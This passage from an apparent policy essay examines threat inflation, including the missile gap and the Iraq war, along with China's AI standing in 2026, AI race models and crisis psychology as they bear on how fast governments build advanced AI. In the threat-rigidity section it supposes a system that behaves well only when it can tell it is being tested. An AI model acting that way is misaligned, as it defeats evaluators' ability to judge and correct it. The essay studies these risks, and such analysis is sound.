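Scholars disagree on which cases succeeded. Sears counted nonproliferation and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. Both positions are defensible. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s, but the countries that have them still keep thousands. Sears's definition allows success to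 mean either reducing the danger or removing it, which are very different standards.

The ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Three concern nuclear weapons in general, a fourth concerns the smoke from using them, and two concern the climate. Only three have detailed studies, and Sears used three explanatory conditions for those, so almost any pattern of outcomes could be made to fit. The number of successes also depends on how the cases are chosen and classified. Moving biological weapons to the failures, as Belfield's objection might suggest, would reduce the successes from four to three. Adding the missile defense treaty would bring them back to four, but national interest mostly explains that case.

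The most serious problem is that rivalry may cause both the national framing and the failure. Two hostile states will naturally describe a new weapon in terms of each other, and they will also find it hard to trust inspections, share secrets or disarm. If so, national language would accompany failure without causing it, and persuading leaders to talk about humanity would change very little unless it also reduced the hostility or made cheating easier to detect.

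The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in both 1946 and 1972, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the atomic talks produced nothing and the biological talks produced a treaty. But the comparison is only limited evidence for the effect of framing, because the two cases also differed in other ways. The bomb had helped to end a world war, while biological weapons had never proved their worth in battle, and by 1972 relations between the two powers were improving. A better test would hold the weapon and the rivalry fixed while the framing changed, for instance when a new leader with different beliefs took office during negotiations. Sears's theory allows for such a test because it includes leaders' beliefs among its conditions.

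The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the theory. Great powers find it hard to act together on a danger when its source also gives them an advantage over each other. It remains uncertain how much of this difficulty comes from the way leaders describe the danger.

### Explanations based on time

Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the failures stem less from rivalry than from modern states' reliance on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely. Saying that nuclear weapons or climate change could end humanity challenges that assumption, and with it the whole system of sovereign states. Leaders who work within that system are therefore inclined to "eternalize" the danger, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this tendency in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in the debates on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992.

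In the atomic case, Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation is hard to separate from Sears's. A government that relies on deterrence, the threat of retaliation, is both competing with a rival and assuming that the competition can continue safely. The climate case separates the two explanations better. The Cold War was ending, so fear of a rival should have been weaker than at almost any time since 1945, yet the 1992 climate convention contained no binding limits on emissions. That favors Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation. The 1987 ozone treaty counts against it, since the same sovereign states agreed in the same period to restrict the chemicals responsible. Industry could replace those chemicals far more easily than coal and oil, and this difference in cost may explain more than either theory.

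A more familiar argument is that leaders and voters care too little about the distant future. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) applies this argument to nuclear weapons. Many people believe these weapons make major wars less frequent but much more destructive. People alive now get most of the benefit, while later generations and other countries bear most of the expected harm.

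If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, an invented figure, a president would face a risk of about 4% over a four-year term and might reasonably turn to more urgent problems. Over a century the risk would be about 63%, yet each president could make the same choice for the same reason until war came. The article suggests that voters neglect the risk for less calculated reasons. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they feel unable to do anything about it.

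Timing also affects whether governments can still choose. When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it, and it is hard to give up. The author thinks the same could happen with AI if the chance of disaster looked low at each step while the total risk kept growing.

A country with no enemies could make the same mistake with a profitable but dangerous technology, but rivalry probably makes it more likely. Much of the benefit people see in nuclear weapons comes from having an enemy to deter, and a leader who fears losing a race has even less reason to think about the next century.

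### The risks of speaking for humanity

National framings may be dangerous, but some security scholars think leaders would create other dangers by presenting advanced AI as a threat to all of humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond directly to Sears and warn that securing humanity could become the work of a "global security elite" that serves already dominant states.

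Humanity cannot appoint a representative, so whoever claims to protect it also decides what it needs. Hobson and Corry note that governments and empires have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization, sometimes against people they did not count as fully human. Talk of a single humanity can also hide how unequally people contribute to a danger and suffer from it. Vuori adds that speakers who make global security claims often hide the claims' "author", so that one state's interest looks like everyone's.

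The atomic talks show how reasonable that suspicion can be. Baruch may have been sincere when he spoke of saving the world, but he also proposed that the United States keep its bombs during the transition. The Soviets had grounds to fear that an authority without a veto would follow the American majority at the UN. They could have been right about who would hold power even if they misjudged American motives.

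Hobson and Corry also worry about how far the extraordinary measures could reach. If officials treat every condition that might one day lead to harm as an emergency, almost anything can justify intervention. As an example, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilization. In their reading, it leads to worldwide surveillance and preventive policing.

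These warnings about what could happen have to be weighed against the harm from doing nothing. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* describes how scholars first stressed the damage that security claims do to political debate and later saw that such claims can also put neglected global threats on the agenda. The ozone treaty suggests that states can act together on a danger to everyone without creating a global police force. But the treaty required a narrow change to a few industries, and controlling AI might need much more intrusive inspection.

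Sears took the objection seriously. Belfield quotes him asking who defines humanity and for what purposes, and admitting that his own work had glossed over differences between people to create a common "humanity".

Claiming to act for humanity can also hide the dangers of one's own program. Suppose several governments agreed that unsafe AI threatened everyone and built a joint laboratory to develop a safe system before anyone else built a dangerous one. The laboratory would be humanity's remedy, much as the national laboratory was the prime minister's. Shared ownership would not make a fault in its system any less dangerous. But its directors could argue that every month of testing left the world exposed to less careful developers, and member states might hesitate to question a project meant to save them all.

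## How rival programs are exaggerated, and what each error does to the choice of speed

Officials, companies and armed services sometimes exaggerate the danger of a rival's program, which can push a country to build its own too fast. Overlooking the dangers of its own program can have the same effect. An outsider may be unable to tell which mistake a government has made, and better spying would correct only the exaggeration.

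### Where exaggeration comes from

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports. It is hard to judge, because any estimate of a secretive enemy is uncertain. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposed four signs that a speaker has gone beyond ordinary caution:

- The claims go further than disinterested experts would find plausible.
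- The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker demands less proof of alarming reports than of reassuring ones.
- The argument is circular, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and his weapons as evidence of hostility.

Kaufmann found all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003. Political scientists often expect open debate in a democracy to weed out bad arguments for war, and he asked why it had failed.

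Part of his answer is that only the White House has access to everything the intelligence agencies collect, so it can publish what helps its case and keep the rest classified. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but held back 40 caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for nuclear weapons. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

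Weak public scrutiny made this easier. The opposition Democrats were divided, and many feared looking soft on national security. Over two weeks of network television news early in 2003, more than half of the 393 sources quoted on Iraq were American officials, and only 4% were skeptical Americans. The administration had also shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region to whether Iraq would attack Americans at home. Most experts had a settled answer to the first question, but few voters had one to the second, and politicians found it awkward to argue that an enemy might not be planning an attack.

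Kaufmann mentions in a footnote that officials also predicted a short, cheap occupation, and that hardly anyone challenged them before the war. This is a clear case of alarm about a rival alongside neglect of the dangers of the remedy, although the risk was not strictly self-inflicted, because an insurgency needs an enemy. Kaufmann doubts that anyone can say whether a serious debate about those dangers would have changed public opinion.

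Other scholars dispute Kaufmann's account of why the campaign worked. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in an exchange of letters with Kaufmann, *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear after September 11 explains the outcome. Kaufmann warns against predicting the future from one case, although he thinks most of the causes he identified are permanent features of American politics.

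Interest groups, like presidents, can gain from alarm. Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), examined why Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States sometimes expanded too far. He found that groups with narrow interests traded support. A navy might back an army's border war, for example, in return for the army's support for more ships. Each group then tells the public that national survival depends on its project, and its members often come to believe this themselves. A chapter on American threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington, adds that a few groups receive most of the benefits of an ambitious foreign policy, while each citizen bears so little of the cost that hardly anyone organizes against it. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long bipartisan American tradition of winning support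 through fear, with China and climate change as examples, and sees rewards in it as well as risks.

Exaggeration can also have a more innocent explanation. Realists, as described in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009), hold that states must look after themselves because no higher authority will protect them. In their view, leaders sensibly prepare for the worst because they cannot see a rival's intentions, and their estimates look inflated only in hindsight. Psychological biases can also mislead sincere officials. Realists are probably right about many bad estimates, but uncertainty does not explain why an administration would hide its own experts' doubts, unless it thought it had to frighten the public into preparing for a real danger. Some realists are willing to excuse hiding doubts for that reason.

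### The missile gap

The best-documented exaggeration of a rival weapons program began in 1957. That August, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States and that no existing defense could stop. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within weeks, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

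*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection from the CIA and the Kennedy Library, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces that number to an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and the agencies then predicted a fleet of 500. CIA economists later studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19, which suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed, but according to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

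The agencies published their joint judgments in documents called National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. The missile forecasts fell sharply between February 1960, the date of the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and September 1961:

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers in 1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
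|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) | 200 (Army and Navy) to 700 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |

In August 1960 the agencies still could not positively identify any operational Soviet launching site apart from the known test range. They acknowledged in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had too little direct evidence and were relying partly on arguments about what Soviet planners would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates.

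That same month, the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, with the upper end allowing for sites that the satellites might have missed. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

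The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, because it wanted bombers and missiles of its own, and it gave the highest forecast for mid-1963 in all three estimates. Companies had an interest too. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the Soviets had held more missile tests than the six the agency had counted. Lanphier said that Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile ready, so a country with only six could not soon have hundreds in service. Over the following months Dulles and his staff accepted this logic but concluded instead that the forecast was too high.

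Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so had reason to guess low, but their figure of about 50 launchers for 1961 was still at least twice the later estimate. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his arsenal, and in February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. Without photographs, the Americans had little means of proving that missiles did not exist.

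After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. It's hard to say how many it would have pursued with accurate estimates, because the Soviet test and the satellite were both real.

### Programs that governments underestimated

The September 1961 estimate, which cut the supposed Soviet ICBM force to almost nothing, also corrected an underestimate of Soviet medium-range missiles. In August 1960 the agencies had expected these to level off at about 250 launchers. They now expected between 350 and 450, including a new type with a longer range, and admitted they had underestimated how many of these weapons Soviet planners wanted. Most of the launchers already in place were within range of Europe. American officials had therefore worried too much about missiles that could hit the United States and too little about those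 that could hit its allies.

Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program much more seriously. They suspected that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty, especially after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but did not learn the scale of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

Khrushchev boasted about his missiles because he wanted the Americans to fear them, whereas later Soviet leaders had to hide a biological weapons program that violated a treaty they had signed. The missiles were also easier to detect, because an early ICBM needed a large launch complex near a railroad, while a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Analysts may therefore tend to overestimate what a rival advertises and underestimate what it conceals, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

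A correct estimate of the Soviet germ program would have justified alarm, but probably not reviving the American program, which had added little to the country's defenses. Vaccines or a demand for inspections would have made more sense. Even an accurate and frightening estimate of a rival's program is a reason to go faster only if doing so reduces the danger from that rival.

### China's position in late 2026

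A rival's AI program, unlike a missile force, has no launchers to count. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found critics objecting that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect. But much of the Chinese industry is unusually open. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them directly, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles.

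China is close behind on those tests. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap is larger for some skills. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

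On computing power, however, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Aschenbrenner had expected China's speed at building power plants to help it catch up, but so far chips seem to limit it more than electricity does. That may change. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to the Chinese company DeepSeek, Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, though serving users is less demanding than training a new system.

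A speaker could cite the three months to alarm an audience or the 7% to reassure it. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Benchmark scores show what released models can do today, while computing power is a better guide to who could train a far stronger system next year or run millions of copies of it. Neither figure covers a country's whole program, because Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two nations and Raschka's calculation leaves out models that companies have built but not released. The Soviet cases suggest particular care with anything China has a reason to hide, such as military systems.

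None of this shows that anybody has exaggerated China's progress as the Air Force exaggerated Soviet missiles. A three-month gap is short, and the six-month safety pause in Aschenbrenner's plan would last twice as long as the gap. The measurements cannot settle how China would use a lead, and claims about intentions proved hardest to challenge in the Iraq debate.

### Companies and the China argument

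Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accuses American AI companies and politicians of using China as an argument against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country should give up safety oversight now to gain a lead and write the rules later from a position of strength.

Most of Abiri's evidence about companies comes from the advice they gave the US government in March 2025, when it was preparing an AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state regulation could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a global competition and asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted the government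 to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. Abiri finds the same habit in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri stresses how close China has come, citing a 2025 report in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He doesn't accuse the companies of exaggerating China's strength, and he accepts that AI raises real security problems. He objects to the argument that the United States should regulate less because China is close, which he says relies on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows companies down, and that going faster makes the country safer.

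His case against the first assumption is strong, but it can also be used against him. If leads disappear within months, a country gains little by giving up safety for one, but it could also lose its lead within months by slowing down alone. On the second, he concedes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car makers found ways to meet exhaust standards and still sell cars, but a rule that required testers to finish before a new model could be trained would almost certainly slow development somewhat. The third assumption matters most here, because testing it requires an estimate of how much danger the extra speed creates at home.

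The companies had an obvious interest in what they told the government, as Lanphier did when he visited the CIA. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Chinese leaders have openly said they want to lead, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri finds a similar trade in Beijing, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing when it issued rules for generative AI in 2023, though it kept security assessments. He admits the evidence from China is more circumstantial, because its government deliberates in private.

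The American companies' position has also shifted since Abiri's examples. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to hold back smaller ones. Critics have thus attributed both opposition to regulation and support for it to the companies' self-interest, so we can't use that motive to judge which position is right.

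### A worked example of choosing a speed

An example with invented numbers shows how an exaggeration differs from an omission. Suppose a leader must choose the speed *s* at which to build an advanced AI system, from 0 (the most cautious pace) to 1 (the fastest possible).

The chance that the rival causes a catastrophe is 0.30(1 − *s*). It is 30% at the slowest pace and falls steadily to zero at full speed. The chance that the home program causes one is 0.05 + 0.30*s*². It starts at 5% and reaches 35% at full speed, and because *s* is squared, each further increase in speed adds more danger than the one before. Assume that the two catastrophes would be equally bad and that at most one of them can happen. Their chances can then simply be added:

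Total risk = 0.35 − 0.30*s* + 0.30*s*²

The total is lowest where a little more speed adds as much danger at home as it removes abroad. Setting the derivative to zero gives −0.30 + 0.60*s* = 0, so the best speed is 0.5. At that speed, the rival contributes 15% and the home program 12.5%, for a total of 27.5%.

The table shows what happens when the leader gets something wrong:

| What the leader counts | Speed chosen | Risk the leader expects | True risk |
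|---|---|---|---|
| Both dangers, correctly | 0.5 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Only the rival | 1 | 0% | 35% |
| Both, with the rival's danger doubled | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| Both, with the rival's danger halved | 0.25 | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Only the home program | 0 | 5% | 35% |

Leaving out the home program and doubling the danger from the rival both lead to full speed and a true risk of 35%. Better intelligence about the rival would correct only the exaggeration. A leader who learned that the doubled figure was wrong would slow down to 0.5. A leader who had never counted the home program would stay at full speed, even if spies found that the rival was only a tenth as dangerous as the original figure, because going faster would still appear to reduce danger without adding any. The true risk would stay at 35%, whereas a speed of 0.05 would have reduced it to about 8%.

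A claim that looks exaggerated may be correct. If the rival is in fact twice as dangerous, full speed is the right choice, because it gives a total risk of 35%, compared with 42.5% at half speed. A critic who saw only a government racing ahead could not tell whether it had inflated the threat, forgotten its own program or judged both dangers accurately. In this example, ignoring the rival adds exactly as much risk as ignoring the home program.

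The leaders who choose full speed would differ in how they respond to a safety measure. Suppose a set of tests would halve the part of the home danger that comes from speed but limit the program to a speed of 0.95. A leader who had doubled the rival's danger would accept the tests, because that leader's estimate of the risk would fall from 35% to about 22%. A leader who had left out the danger from the home program would refuse them because of the delay, as would the parliament that always put the neighboring country first. A government's response to safety measures that slow its program only slightly is therefore better evidence of neglect than the speed it chooses.

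The result depends on the shapes of the curves, and nobody knows the real ones. If speed added only half as much danger at home, full speed would be the best choice, and a leader who overlooked the home program's danger would choose correctly by luck. The example also varies only speed, so it leaves out safer ways of gaining a lead, such as the better security that Aschenbrenner wants.

### When the rival can respond

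The rival in the worked example never reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team considers what the others will do. It uses *s* for safety, which is roughly the opposite of the speed above.

Each team in their model has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

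Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own. If every team's safety level is *s*, winning is worth *es* more to a team than losing to an equally careful rival. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, for an expected gain of *es*ε/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is μ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own choice. If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

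With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams would choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the two teams cut their enmity to 0.5, both would choose full safety and the danger would disappear. A speaker can therefore make a race more dangerous without saying anything false about a rival's technology, by persuading people that the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Claims of a missile gap exaggerated capability, while the claims about Saddam Hussein's willingness to attack the United States came closer to exaggerating enmity. Satellites could not have corrected the claims about Saddam's willingness to attack.

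In the model, more information can raise the risk. If the two fully hostile teams know their own skill, or both teams' skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team sets its safety equal to the size of its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team that discovers a rival just behind it will cut safety to almost nothing. Better intelligence helped in the worked example because the leader had started with an exaggerated figure, but it would do harm if it revealed that a rival was closer than anyone had thought. According to Hatz, closely matched competitors were also particularly dangerous in a later model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), and investing in safety could raise the total risk by encouraging teams to deploy less mature systems sooner.

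Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simple. It assumes that one team wins everything and that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, and it leaves out negotiation and inspections, which real governments can use. Still, the model is a useful warning against assuming that every reckless race comes from neglect. Its teams know the exact chance that their own system will cause a disaster and take full account of it, yet the two hostile teams still accept a 50% risk. If both forgot that danger, they would see no downside to cutting safety and would drop it to zero, which makes disaster certain in the model.

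## How crisis and enmity affect judgment

Real leaders, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, have to estimate how dangerous their own program is, often in a hurry and with an enemy in mind. Psychologists have studied how pressure narrows attention and how people judge deliberate harm differently from accidents. A government could suffer from either problem alone, since an earthquake can narrow officials' attention without an enemy, and officials can overrate an enemy for decades without a deadline. Very little of this research concerns AI, so applying it to misalignment is mostly inference.

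### What makes a situation a crisis

In 1969 the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens something decision-makers value highly, leaves them little time to respond, and takes them by surprise. Michael Brecher later dropped surprise from the definition, since governments can see some crises coming, and added a high chance of war.

A long rivalry over AI is not a crisis by Hermann's definition because, although the stakes are high, it lasts for years and everyone can see it. Particular days within it could qualify, such as the day a president learns that a rival has built a system far stronger than any at home. A speaker can also create time pressure, as the prime minister in the invented example would by telling parliament it must vote on the safety review by Friday. Findings about crises apply fairly well to moments like these, but it is less clear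 that they apply to officials who have heard the same warning every week for five years.

### Threat rigidity

Management researchers often explain narrowing with what Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) called the threat-rigidity effect. They argued that under threat, people take in less information and control passes to fewer people. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the article, explains that both changes push people toward the response they have practiced most. Staw and his co-authors proposed the same pattern for individuals, groups and organizations. They drew on earlier research, including mid-century experiments on stress, and collected no new data.

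Suppose an engineer at the national laboratory notices that a new system behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. In an ordinary month, the engineer writes a report, the safety office reads it, and a minister eventually hears about it. In an emergency, five people make the decisions, and they have time for only two briefings a day, both about the neighboring country. None of the five has seen the engineer's report, so they have left out the risk without deciding to.

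If organizations under threat fall back on practiced responses, this could either harm or help safety. A laboratory that has spent years building larger and larger systems will probably respond to a threat by building another. An inspectorate that has spent years testing reactors should likewise respond by testing, and it might keep to its checklist even when everyone else wanted to drop it. Rigidity would then be a danger mainly where safety work is too new to have become a habit, which is probably true of much AI development.

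In this research, a "threat" is an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999, *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*). A rival's breakthrough clearly fits that definition, but a fault inside one's own system fits it badly. The thesis therefore suggests that the rival will set off the narrowing and that people will stop noticing the fault, among other things.

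The evidence for the threat-rigidity thesis is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 40 years of work on the thesis and found that researchers had often strayed from its assumptions and done little to develop it. They asked for clearer answers about which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. According to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, practiced responses sometimes work well but often fail against large, unforeseen threats. Training may also help. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods from organizations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents, and from airlines, which teach junior crew to question the captain.

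### Groupthink

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved a landing by about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) how able people could have approved such a poor plan. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress can come to care more about agreeing than about judging the alternatives realistically. They feel invulnerable, think of the enemy as weak or evil, and keep their doubts to themselves. Some act as "mindguards" who protect the leader from unwelcome views. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the landing in writing, recalled that the president's brother Robert took him aside and told him not to push the matter further. Schlesinger later reproached himself for having said so little in the meetings.

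A group like this would probably find a hazard in its own program harder to discuss than a danger from abroad. A minister who reports a fault at the national laboratory is criticizing the group's own project and may seem to be helping the other side, while one who raises a new fear about the neighboring country confirms what colleagues already believe. This is an inference from Janis's account, because his cases concerned bad plans for dealing with enemies, and none involved an accident in the planners' own technology.

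Janis also chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in the failures. Roderick Kramer returned to the Bay of Pigs in 1998 with records that Janis did not have, and thought Kennedy's political worries explained the decision better than the group's wish for harmony. James Esser's review of the experiments, published the same year, found little consistent support for the importance of a close-knit group. The leader's behavior seems to matter more. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while how close the members were made no clear difference. A prime minister who opens the meeting by saying that the laboratory must go faster may therefore do more to silence the engineer than friendship among the ministers does.

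### Believing that a policy has no costs

People dislike admitting that two things they value conflict. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis illustrated how they avoid doing so with the American debate over a nuclear test ban. Supporters of a ban usually believed that testing endangered people's health, worsened international relations, and would do little to improve weapons. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points. But the harm that fallout does to children is unrelated to whether testing produces a better warhead, so people who judged each question separately should often have reached a mixed answer, such as that the tests were dangerous but militarily useful.

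The example is unusually close to AI because the fallout came from the country's own tests and could do harm without an enemy. Someone who avoided the trade-off in the same way might favor a fast AI program and also believe that the rival is close behind, that misalignment is unlikely and that longer testing would teach engineers very little. Such a person discounts the risk of misalignment rather than omitting it. Critics of the program can make the same mistake if they believe that the system is dangerous and then find it convenient to believe that the rival is years behind.

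Believing that one policy serves two goals is only weak evidence that someone is avoiding a trade-off, since two goals sometimes do go together. Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead would serve both national survival and safety. Someone avoiding a trade-off would say this, but so would someone who had looked carefully and found no conflict. He does admit that a safety pause would use up some of the lead, which counts in his favor. People may also hold opinions that fit together because they got them all from the same newspaper or party.

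### Pressure can also sharpen attention

In October 1962, Kennedy and many of his advisers from the Bay of Pigs faced a much worse crisis, over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They spent days debating a blockade, air strikes, an invasion and a trade of missiles. Janis used this case as an example of good decision-making. Kennedy had changed how the group worked since the Bay of Pigs, partly by having people argue against the favored plan, so the group's procedures may have mattered more than the stress.

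In 1977, Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared several crises by scoring leaders' messages for how many sides of a question they recognized and connected. The messages were simpler in crises that led to war, such as 1914, than in those that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis. This fits the idea that narrow thinking is dangerous, but it also shows that a severe crisis does not always produce narrow thinking. The decision to fight could also explain the simpler messages, because a leader who has already made that decision has little reason to write a nuanced one.

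Irving Janis and Leon Mann suggested in 1977 that stress makes people search for options and weigh them carefully, as long as they think a better option exists and they have time to find it. If that is right, an AI race that moves month by month should leave time for careful review. The danger of poor judgment would be greatest when a decision is due within hours.

Leaders who watch an adversary carefully can still miss a hazard created by their own side. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. The president's advisers had spent nearly two weeks examining Soviet moves, but nobody had thought to cancel the flight. The risk was not strictly self-inflicted,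 since serious harm would have required a Soviet reaction.

### Why deliberate harm looks larger

None of the research on pressure explains why people would worry more about an enemy's system than about an equally dangerous one of their own. Experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) suggest one reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a study in which participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Some learned that the executive had done it on purpose, to make people work harder, while others learned that it was a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who thought the loss was deliberate judged it more damaging to the employees and their families.

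Ames and Fiske then used a task with a correct answer. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage and watched a series of losses appear on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They estimated the total, which was $2,862. Participants who believed that a drought had caused the shortage gave an average of $2,753, while those who believed that a man had diverted the water gave an average of $5,120, about 79% too high. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor giving them a separate space for the extra damages they wanted the man to pay as punishment removed the difference.

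The original article, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, reports that the wish to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect. In a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske measured that wish more directly, by how much effort people put into blaming and how long they kept at it.

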